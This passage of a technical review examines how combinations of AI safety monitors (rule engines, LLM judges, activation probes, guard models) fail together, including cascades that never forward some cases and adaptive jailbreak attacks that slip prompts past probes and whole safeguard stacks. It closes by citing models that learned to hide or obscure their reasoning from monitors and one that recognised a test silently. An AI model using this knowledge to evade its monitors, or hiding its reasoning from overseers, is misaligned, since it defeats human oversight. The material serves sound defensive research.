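An operator can reduce the false alarms by accepting the judge's alarms only when the judge is confident. In Yang's June report, adding a Sonnet judge this way cut misses on the 630 actions from 6.1% to 0.9% and left false alarms at 2.1%. Yang set the confidence thresholds by hand and reported the best result for each collection, so a new operator should expect somewhat worse results.

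This arrangement did not work on the cloud actions because the judge could add alarms but could not cancel the rules' false ones. The combination gave the right verdict on about 78% of actions, compared with about 85% for the best judge alone. Yang recommends letting the judge overrule the rules on unfamiliar actions, but a judge with that power can also cancel the rules' correct alarms.

The newer DeepSeek judge may also rely on surface cues. It shared 6 of the rules' 17 false alarms, and all six were on harmless cloud-related commands that resembled data theft or probing. Six cases are too few to be sure, but if the judge reacts to the same patterns as the rules, it is a less useful example of a shortcut-avoiding monitor.

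### What remains uncertain about independence

Yang found no correlation between the rules' misses and the judges' misses across all 560 dangerous actions, but could not establish that the misses were independent. The planned test used the odds ratio, which is the odds that the rules miss an action the judge misses, divided by the odds that they miss one the judge catches. Independent errors give a ratio of 1. Yang decided in advance to accept the rules and a judge as independent only if the data showed that the ratio was between 0.5 and 2.

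No pair passed. The 90% interval for the ratio ran from 0.37 to 1.79 for the rules and Opus, and from 0.31 to 10.02 for the rules and GPT-5.5. Three of the four pairs had too few misses to pass even if the measured ratio had been exactly 1. Seven joint misses are compatible with a true joint miss rate from 0.5% to 2.6%, so the 1.3% figure is imprecise.

All four rule pairs passed a looser test, which required only that φ be below 0.30. The pair of GPT-5.5 and Sonnet also passed, although its odds ratio was 8.5, so Yang rejected the test as evidence of independence.

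It is also unclear from the data why the judges missed the same actions. Some actions may be hard for any monitor, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, or the judges may share a particular weakness. Yang rated each action's difficulty by how many of the other monitors missed it, then checked how much of a pair's overlap in misses remained among actions of similar difficulty. Difficulty explained 32% to 62% of the excess joint misses, depending on the monitors used for the ratings and how Yang counted referrals. The rest could come from a shared weakness or from difficulty that the ratings didn't capture.

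Yang tested whether disguised commands were a shared weakness, using 65 dangerous actions that contained encoded or indirect commands. These defeated two judges at once less often than other actions of similar difficulty did, but no pair of judges missed more than three of them, so the test was weak. Nobody had designed the disguises to get past these monitors. Someone who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them, and could try to mislead the judge with the same text.

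Monitors can also fail together because they depend on the same evidence. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) found that, in tests of payment approval, monitors reading the same source tended to be wrong together, whichever models they used, and that adding a rule engine helped. All the monitors in Yang's study read the text of the proposed action, so none could detect a danger that appeared only elsewhere, such as inside a package the action would install. Giving one monitor access to that information might help more than adding another model or set of patterns, but Yang did not test this.

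## Anthropic's combination of a probe and a text classifier

All the monitors in Yang's study read the text of a proposed action. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic researchers published in January 2026, describes a safeguard for Claude models that pairs a fine-tuned text classifier with a linear probe that reads the model's activations. The safeguard is meant to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The researchers wanted the combination to be accurate and use little compute. They did not classify the two monitors by their reliance on shortcuts, so there is only indirect evidence on whether the pair combines a shortcut-reliant monitor with a shortcut-avoiding one.

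### How the probe works

The probe reads Claude's activations at every layer as Claude writes each token. It joins them into one long list of numbers, ψₜ, and computes a score

zₜ = W·ψₜ + b

where W holds one learned weight for each number and b is a constant. The score is the log-odds that the exchange (the user's prompt and the answer so far) is harmful. An alarm stops the answer partway through.

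A single odd token could briefly push the score up, so during training the researchers average the scores of the last 16 tokens. If fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8, the average is about −1.4, which still indicates a harmless exchange. In use, the probe keeps a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because this requires storing only one number.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, which causes a problem. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to describe a weapon. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the shared paragraph. The researchers instead multiply the penalty for each token's error by a weight

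wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄/τ)

where z̄ₜ is the averaged score, the sum runs over all tokens in the exchange, and τ, which they set to 1, controls how sharply the weights differ. A token with an averaged score of 4 gets about 1,100 times the weight of one with −3. The probe can therefore give the shared paragraph a low score at almost no cost. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless answer is expensive, as it would be in use, where one alarm is enough to stop the answer.

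More attacks succeeded when the researchers left out the averaging or the weighting, or used fewer layers. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Reading every layer still takes little compute. On the 27-billion-parameter open model Gemma 3, an all-layer probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

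### The pair against two text classifiers

The researchers compared the probe with two text classifiers. The small one was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the extra-small one came from an internal model about a third of that size. The test used about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to get weapons information out of a model. None of these people's attempts were in the classifiers' training data.

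An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful answer and the monitor raised no alarm at any point. This rule may make every monitor look better than it is, because an alarm near the end comes after the user has read most of the answer. The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor or pair flagged 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

The probe let through fewer attacks than the extra-small classifier and almost as few as the small one. To combine two monitors, the researchers averaged their scores:

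z = α·z₁ + (1 − α)·z₂

The probe and the small classifier together let through substantially fewer attacks than either did alone. Adding the extra-small classifier to the small one helped only modestly. The comparison is fairer than most because it holds false alarms on ordinary chat constant and includes a pair of text classifiers.

The researchers chose α for each pair to minimise successful attacks on the test exchanges, which makes the pairs' results look better than they would on new exchanges. The effect is probably small, because they tuned only one number on thousands of exchanges, and equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and the small classifier. They tuned the pair of text classifiers the same way, so the tuning is unlikely to explain why the mixed pair did better.

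However, the probe may have helped more than the extra-small classifier because it was more accurate, rather than because its errors were less correlated with the small classifier's. Testing a second text classifier as accurate as the probe would have separated these two explanations.

The researchers argue that the probe draws on different signals than a text classifier does. Rank correlation, which measures how similarly two monitors order the exchanges from least to most suspicious, was lower between the probe and the small classifier than between the two text classifiers. The lower correlation is notable because the probe learned from the same kind of exchanges, with labels from another text classifier.

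But rank correlation covers all the exchanges, whereas the joint miss rate depends on the few attacks that get through. If 1.4% of 7,000 attacks succeed, about 100 get through. Two monitors could rank the other 6,900 quite differently and still miss the same 100. A count of the attacks that both missed would be better evidence.

### The production cascade

In production, the probe screens every exchange and escalates those that score above a threshold. A classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 then reads the escalated exchange, and the final score is

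z = 0.55·z_probe + 0.45·z_classifier

In December 2025, Anthropic ran this system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, a trial that runs alongside the live service. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the final score flagged 0.05%. The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 exchanges it received.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, reports that the system adds about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4.0 traffic and describes the 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. The technical paper includes less favorable comparisons. Its version of the previous generation refused 0.073% of production traffic, and a cascade of two text classifiers refused only 0.036%. These figures come from different periods, so small differences may not mean much. The clearer gain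 over the text-only cascade is a reduction in computation by a factor of about eight.

The researchers also tested a probe-first cascade on the fixed collection of attacks. The cascade stopped more of them than the small classifier did when it read all the traffic, and used about a hundredth of the compute. The classifier accounts for nearly all of the cascade's compute, so it can have read only about 1% of the traffic. On these attacks, at least, the gain from combining the scores outweighed the loss from attacks the probe failed to escalate.

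### Cases the second stage never receives

A cascade can do much worse if its first monitor relies on a shortcut. In an invented example, 800 of 1,000 bad cases contain a cue. Each monitor has a loose threshold for forwarding cases and a strict one for blocking them.

| Share of bad cases missed | With cue | Without cue |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut-reliant monitor, loose | 2% | 60% |
| Shortcut-reliant monitor, strict | 15% | 80% |
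| Shortcut-avoiding monitor, loose | 3% | 3% |
| Shortcut-avoiding monitor, strict | 10% | 10% |

The next table assumes that the monitors err independently within each group.

| Arrangement | Bad cases missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Avoiding monitor alone reads everything | 100 |
| Reliant monitor forwards, avoiding monitor decides | 222 |
| Avoiding monitor forwards, reliant monitor decides | 302 |
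| Both read everything, either can block | 28 |

When the reliant monitor comes first, it fails to forward 16 cases with the cue and 120 without it. Even if the avoiding monitor caught everything it received, the cascade would miss those 136 cases, which is more than the avoiding monitor misses alone.

Reversing the order is worse still, because nearly all the cases without the cue reach the shortcut-reliant monitor, which then clears 80% of them. The order matters because the first monitor uses its loose threshold, so a shortcut-reliant monitor causes fewer misses when it runs first. If each monitor kept the same threshold in either position, the order would not affect misses, since the cascade stops a case only when both monitors flag it.

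The any-alarm rule misses the fewest cases, though its advantage would be smaller at an equal false-alarm rate.

In Anthropic's cascade, the probe's score determines whether an exchange is escalated to the classifier, and it also carries more than half the weight in the final score. Suppose the system flags exchanges with a final score of at least 2. The probe gives a harmful exchange −1, just enough to escalate it, and the classifier gives it 5, which corresponds to a more than 99% probability of harm. The final score is 1.7, so the answer goes through. If the two scores were swapped, the final score would be 2.3 and the system would stop the answer.

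### Does the probe rely on topic?

The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did, although all of them flagged the same share of ordinary chat. Reliance on topic would produce this pattern. If harmful training exchanges are full of chemistry and biology, a probe can learn to treat those subjects as signs of harm. Averaging the probe's output over 16 tokens reduces the effect of a single alarming word, but not of a topic that runs through the whole answer.

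Even without using a shortcut, a simple monitor might confuse harmless scientific requests with harmful ones, because the two are similar in substance as well as vocabulary. The written rules behind the training data also separate harmless chemistry from dangerous chemistry. In Anthropic's example, they allow help with college homework but not with making banned chemicals. A tester could rewrite harmful requests in everyday language and harmless ones in technical language, then check whether the probe's verdicts change more than the classifier's.

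*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of test on a different probe. The team trained probes on a Llama model with 70 billion parameters to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their best probe flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors", but cleared it once they removed the word "emergency". Ethical-sounding language could also mislead the probe, as in a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering".

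These examples come from about 100 prompts that the researchers wrote to challenge the probe, so they do not show how often it makes such mistakes. The mistakes occurred even though McKenzie and colleagues had tried to prevent them by removing training examples that a simple word count could classify too easily.

OpenAI deliberately filters by topic in one of its safeguards. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a fast classifier first decides whether content is related to biology, and a more compute-intensive classifier then examines the content it selects. This comes closer to a deliberate pairing of the two kinds of monitor than Anthropic's cascade does. It also shows the structural risk most clearly, since a dangerous biology question that does not look like biology would never reach the second classifier.

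### Google DeepMind's probes

Results from Google DeepMind suggest that a probe can distinguish dangerous requests from harmless questions about dangerous topics at least as well as a language model. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Their main probe flagged 6.7% of harmless security questions that resembled attacks, compared with 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a judge. The probe's training data included such questions, which work much like the counterfactual examples developers use to repair guard models.

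The tests also covered several kinds of shift. The plain attention probe in the table takes a weighted average over all the tokens in a prompt, while the main probe takes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest. Neither probe was trained on long prompts.

| Share of attacks missed | Plain attention probe | Main probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 10.0% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
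| Very long prompts | 87.9% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that turn harmful | 35.9% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreak methods | 2.4% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Requests rewritten as stories | 43.4% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The plain probe probably failed on long prompts because harmless code diluted the signal from a short harmful request. In a cascade that forwarded only the prompts this probe flagged, Flash would never have received 88% of the long-prompt attacks, although it missed only 6% of them on its own. A looser threshold would have forwarded some of them. Training an attention probe on long prompts lowered its miss rate on them to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

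The main probe and Flash each did better than the other on some kinds of attack, but both did worst on stories and conversations. If the five kinds were equally common and errors were independent within each kind, 2.7% of attacks would get past both monitors. If all their errors were independent, their average miss rates of 16.5% and 11.5% would mean only 1.9% got past both. The covariance in Littlewood and Miller's formula is positive because the first figure is higher. An any-alarm rule would still cut misses considerably.

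Other comparisons have found a sharper contrast between monitors' weaknesses. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), an activation-based classifier detected 26 to 36 percentage points more attacks than a text guard in three categories, including jailbreaks and indirect prompt injections. But the text guard detected 97.4% of harmful conversational requests, compared with 64.7% for the activation-based classifier. Their false-alarm rates were similar, at 3.0% and 3.7%, so a general tendency to flag more inputs does not explain the differences.

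### Forwarding only uncertain cases

Anthropic's probe escalates every exchange that scores above a single threshold. Kramár and colleagues instead use two thresholds. Their cascade uses the probe's classification when the score is below the lower threshold or above the upper one, and sends the cases in between to a language model. When the language model was Flash, sending it about 8% of cases gave a lower error than using either the probe or Flash alone.

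The evidence for this gain is weak. The margins of error were wide and mostly overlapped, and the researchers used the test results to identify the best share to forward. Their error measure also weights a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss, so it can improve even if the cascade does not catch more attacks.

McKenzie and colleagues also forward the probe's uncertain cases to a language model, then average the two scores. On data unlike the training examples, their best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations at a 1% false-alarm rate, and the best language model caught 55%. Combining the probe with a small fine-tuned model that was less accurate than the probe still beat either one alone, which suggests that the two made different mistakes. No combination beat the strongest monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model that read every conversation, but the probe and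 small model together used much less compute.

The cascade's method of choosing uncertain cases would need to change for most real traffic. It forwards the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median, partly because the probe's probabilities are poorly calibrated. Half of the test conversations were high-stakes, so the median fell roughly at the boundary between high-stakes and ordinary conversations. If only 1% of conversations were high-stakes, the middle 10% of scores would come almost entirely from ordinary conversations, and the cascade would use its extra checks on those.

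Forwarding uncertain cases also works only if the first monitor's errors fall in the uncertain range. A shortcut-reliant monitor may clear a bad case with high confidence because the cue it relies on is missing. McKenzie and colleagues found that putting a harmful request after a harmless one, such as a request for a travel plan, could lower the probe's score. If the score drops below the uncertain range, the second monitor never receives the case.

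The same problem affects cascades within a single probe. In *Beyond Linear Probes*, Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025) start with a linear probe and add terms for combinations of activations only while the verdict remains uncertain. This performed about as well as always using every term, and used only slightly more computation than the linear probe. But the later terms can't correct a confident mistake by the linear probe, because the cascade stops before computing them. The stages also read the same activations and learn from the same examples, so they are less likely than a probe and a text classifier to have different weaknesses.

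### Translating activations into text

A probe reduces a model's activations to a score, but newer tools turn them into text that a person or a judge can read. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. An audit of Claude Opus 4.6 with this method found signs that the model had recognised a test without saying so. The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truthful descriptions, although the descriptions became more informative during training.

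Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, that Anthropic now bases some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey writes that Anthropic wants such monitors because newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only text may miss more.

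Lindsey's warning is about translation tools, not linear probes, but it matters for where an operator puts such a tool in a stack. At the front of a cascade, the tool would be the primary defence, whereas under an any-alarm rule the other monitors would still see every case. A judge that reads the translations may also react to alarming words in them.

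## Seven stacked safeguards under an adapting attacker

Yang's test actions came from fixed collections, so nobody reworded them after seeing which ones got through. Yang warns that near-independence on such data does not protect a stack from an attacker who targets the cases every layer misses. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested a stack against adaptive attacks. They put seven safeguards around a language model, attacked each one separately, and then attacked all seven together.

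Two of the safeguards check only surface features of a prompt. The likelihood filter blocks text that the protected model finds improbable, and the anomaly filter blocks prompts with unusual tokens. A guard model with eight billion parameters checks prompts and responses, and two linear probes read the protected model's activations at an early and a middle layer. The last two safeguards change how the model answers. A priming prompt makes it more likely to refuse, and a perturbation check runs several copies of the prompt with some characters changed and follows the majority of the responses. The likelihood filter is clearly shortcut-reliant, and the guard model comes closest to being shortcut-avoiding, although Alotaibi and Ahmed did not test which cues it ignores.

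The safeguards protected Vicuna and Llama 2, two seven-billion-parameter models from 2023. Most of the results come from Vicuna, which refuses less often. Alotaibi and Ahmed chose a weak model because nobody can measure how failures coincide if attacks almost never succeed. The figures are therefore a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed against current models or commercial safeguards. The tests also used single prompts, not longer conversations.

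### Three different quantities

Alotaibi and Ahmed distinguish three things people may mean when they say two safeguards fail together. Shared vulnerability means that the same harmful requests get past each safeguard when someone attacks it on its own. The joint miss rate counts single prompts that get past both. The stack's attack success rate is the share of requests that succeed when someone attacks the whole stack.

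Suppose a stack consists of a word filter and a judge, and an attacker has ten harmful requests. Attacking each monitor separately, the attacker finds wordings that get eight requests past the filter and different wordings that get the same eight past the judge. If each monitor stops every prompt written for the other, their joint miss rate on these 16 prompts is zero, even though both are vulnerable to the same requests. The attacker can still look for wordings that get past both monitors at once. That search might succeed for all eight requests or for none, and either outcome would be consistent with the earlier results.

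### Sharp but brittle

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested several attacks with 100 harmful requests. One adds the same odd-looking text to every request and does not adapt. Another produces fluent prompts and adapts them to each safeguard. A third also adapts but tries only about a thirtieth as many prompts. An attack succeeded if the prompt got past the safeguard and an automated grader judged the model's answer harmful.

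| Vicuna with one safeguard | Odd-text attack succeeds | Fluent attack succeeds | Low-budget attack succeeds | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 74% | 22% | 8% |
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 72% | 24% | 8% |
| Anomaly filter | 32% | 74% | 24% | 8% |
| Early-layer probe | 32% | 75% | 21% | 15% |
| Middle-layer probe | 29% | 73% | 21% | 26% |
| Priming prompt | 13% | 75% | 7% | 39% |
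| Perturbation check | 5% | 65% | 19% | 20% |
| Guard model | 0% | 3% | 19% | 26% |

The likelihood filter blocked all 100 odd-text prompts and none of 100 fluent ones at the same threshold. A developer who tested it against only one of these attacks would have misjudged how well it stops the other.

On unaltered prompts, the middle-layer probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUROC of 0.93 and blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests, but it blocked none of the 300 prompts that the fluent attack adapted to it. Lowering the threshold would not have helped, because the attack had moved the adapted prompts' scores into the range of harmless prompts. The early-layer probe seems to have relied largely on topic, since it distinguished two collections of harmless prompts from each other (AUROC 0.87) better than it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones (0.64).

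Newer probes have not solved this. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings Google used when it deployed probes on Gemini, write that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

The guard model cut the fluent attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, so a developer who tested only with that attack might have kept the guard and dropped the other safeguards. But the low-budget attack succeeded 19% of the time against the guard, compared with 22% against no safeguard. The priming prompt did nothing against the fluent attack but cut the low-budget attack's success rate to 7%. The comparison with the unprotected model is rough, because attacks on a safeguard could start from prompts that had already worked without it. Still, a more thorough search cannot explain why the low-budget attack did better against the guard, because it tried far fewer prompts than the fluent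 attack.

This reversal is the study's best evidence for keeping different kinds of safeguard. But Alotaibi and Ahmed report results for the low-budget attack only against single safeguards, so it is unclear whether the guard and the priming prompt together would have stopped more than the priming prompt alone.

### The control with no safeguard

To measure shared vulnerability, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the fluent attack against each safeguard separately and recorded which of the 100 requests succeeded. Among the 15 pairs without the guard model, the correlation φ between these records ranged from 0.49 to 0.65. This is not strong evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses, because when the attack was repeated on the model with no safeguard, the correlation averaged 0.62 between runs.

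Five pairs of safeguards were above the control's average of 0.62, but none clearly exceeded it. The largest difference was 0.026, while the three estimates behind the average ranged from 0.56 to 0.66. There was still no clear difference when the researchers replaced the automated grader's labels with a person's on the answers that person had checked.

Much of the correlation arises because some requests are easy to get answered whatever the safeguard, which is the effect of case difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's model. When Alotaibi and Ahmed adjusted for how often each request succeeded with no safeguard, the average φ among the 15 pairs fell by 71%, from 0.585 to 0.171. The reduction was smaller with the low-budget attack (48%) and on Llama 2 (34%).

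The control is a hard test to pass, however, because the attacks involve chance. Two runs against the same safeguard produced records that correlated at only 0.42 to 0.65, so even two identical safeguards would barely exceed 0.62, if at all. Five of the six safeguards other than the guard also hardly affected the fluent attack, so comparing two of them is much like running the control again. The result therefore does not show whether two effective safeguards would share weaknesses.

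### The same prompts for every safeguard

Alotaibi and Ahmed then gave every safeguard the same 800 fluent prompts, taken from the attacks on each safeguard and on the unprotected model. The likelihood filter and the early-layer probe blocked none of them, so the model's own answers decided every outcome for both. Their φ was therefore exactly 1, which doesn't show that they share every weakness. The anomaly filter blocked 7 prompts, the middle-layer probe 30 and the guard 786.

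A comparison like this needs a run with no safeguard, as Alotaibi and Ahmed recommend. Without one, an evaluator could mistake two inactive monitors for two monitors with the same blind spot.

The number of blocked prompts can also mislead. On Llama 2, the middle-layer probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but outcomes with the probe correlated at 0.965 with those of the unprotected model. Most of the prompts it blocked would have failed anyway. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) describes a similar problem with crediting a guardrail for all of a system's refusals. The guardrail produced 41% to 45% of the refusals when it could read what the attacker sent, and none when the attack came through a channel it did not read.

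### Attacking the whole stack

The fluent attack succeeded in 7 of 300 attempts against all seven safeguards together and 9 of 300 against the guard alone, so the other six added almost nothing against this attack. Without the guard, 57% of attacks succeeded against the six together, compared with 65% against the strongest of them, the perturbation check, alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed also attacked four pairs of safeguards, and no pair did better than its stronger member alone.

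An operator who had tested the six safeguards only one at a time might have expected a success rate of 47%, the share of requests that succeeded in all six separate attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between 47% and 57% to interactions between the safeguards, but chance could explain part of it. Two attacks on the unprotected model each succeed on 74% of requests, and their records have a φ of 0.62. By the formula for the joint miss rate, both succeed on

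0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26 = 66.7%

of requests. Merely requiring two successes lowers the figure by about seven percentage points, although there is no safeguard. The gaps for the four pairs were between seven and nine points.

Whatever the cause, combining the results of separate attacks made the stack look safer than it was. An attacker needs one prompt that gets past the whole stack, rather than a success in each of six separate searches. On Llama 2, the six safeguards let 6.3% of attacks succeed, compared with the 1.3% predicted from the separate results. The priming prompt alone let through 5.3%.

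### False refusals

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tried 100 harmless requests on the same topics as the harmful ones. Sixty of them led to a refusal with at least one safeguard tested alone. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that no single safeguard had refused. Luck in an attacker's search cannot explain this gap, because nobody adapted the harmless requests and the figures were the same in all three runs.

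The extra refusals arose because two of the safeguards, the priming prompt and the perturbation check, change how the model answers. Together they caused refusals that neither caused alone. The false-alarm rate of an any-alarm stack can therefore be predicted from its members' alarms only if no member changes the model's answers or another member's inputs.

Compared with the guard alone, the full stack stopped two more of the 300 fluent attacks and refused 57 more of the 100 harmless requests. It also refused 398 of 400 other harmless requests from a benchmark designed to provoke false refusals.

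The rates would be much lower on ordinary traffic, because these harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Alotaibi and Ahmed set each filter and probe to block about 1% of general instructions. At that threshold, the middle-layer probe blocked 26% of the harmless requests in the 100-request test.

Stacking safeguards can have much smaller side effects. In *The Price of Safety*, Bhowmik (2026) tested four safeguards for an AI agent's memory on ordinary conversations and found no detectable loss of accuracy, alone or together, although the tests could have missed a loss of a few percentage points. But one safeguard raised false alarms that the accuracy scores did not reflect. It withheld at least one memory on 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 of its removals found good grounds for only 2.

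The trade-off between safety and helpfulness also depends on which safeguards a developer combines. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested combinations on older models that read both text and images. When they combined methods that make a model more likely to refuse requests in general, the model became safer but less helpful. Pairing one such method with one that helps the model tell harmful requests from harmless ones gave a better balance.

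### Keeping a brittle layer

The main argument for keeping a brittle layer is that many attackers do not adapt to it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested ten published attacks against six filters, and at least one filter could detect nearly every attack. Attacks not designed to evade filters were the easiest to catch. Some more advanced attacks evaded detection better but were less successful overall. A brittle layer can therefore stop crude attempts and limit what a more skilled attacker can write.

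A simple rule at the entrance may also narrow the task of the controls behind it. In web security, *JANUS* (2026) recommends using such a rule as a lightweight first filter.

In Alotaibi and Ahmed's experiment, the likelihood filter added little protection. It forced attackers to write fluent prompts, but the fluent attack succeeded about as often with the filter as without it, and far more often than the odd-text attack did against no safeguard. The guard alone stopped every odd-text attack, so adding the filter to it would not have stopped any more of them.

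Every layer uses up some of the false alarms an operator can tolerate. Suppose the limit is 1% of harmless prompts, and a judge that uses the whole allowance misses 10% of attacks. If a brittle filter uses half of that allowance, the judge has to flag fewer prompts and misses 13%. Suppose also that the filter catches every crude attack but no adapted ones. If the judge misses crude and adapted attacks equally often, adding the filter reduces missed attacks only when more than 23% of attacks are crude. If the judge already catches all the crude ones, adding the filter makes the stack miss more attacks.

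Some brittle layers raise very few false alarms, though. The likelihood filter blocked none of the 100 harmless requests, and eight text patterns in Bhowmik's test flagged none of the 2,250 conversation turns they checked. But the priming prompt raised refusals of harmless requests from 8% to 39%. One filter in Xin and colleagues' tests caught nearly every attack but also flagged every harmless prompt. An operator should therefore measure each layer's false alarms before dismissing it as brittle or keeping it for its catch rate.

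A brittle layer at the front can also hide weaknesses further back, because the attacks it stops never reach the later layers. *JANUS* recommends replaying attacks with individual rules switched off, which exposes redundant rules and any layer the whole stack depends on. An operator can do the same with AI monitors, but would need newly adapted attacks as well as old ones.

Training a model against a monitor can likewise remove the cue that the monitor depends on. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) found that adding a monitor's verdict to the training reward made models' written reasoning more obscure and the monitor less accurate. Further training can sometimes reverse such damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) studied a model that had learned, from documents describing a monitor, to hide its reasoning. Further training raised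 the share of its deceptive responses that the monitor caught from 39.5% to 93.1%.
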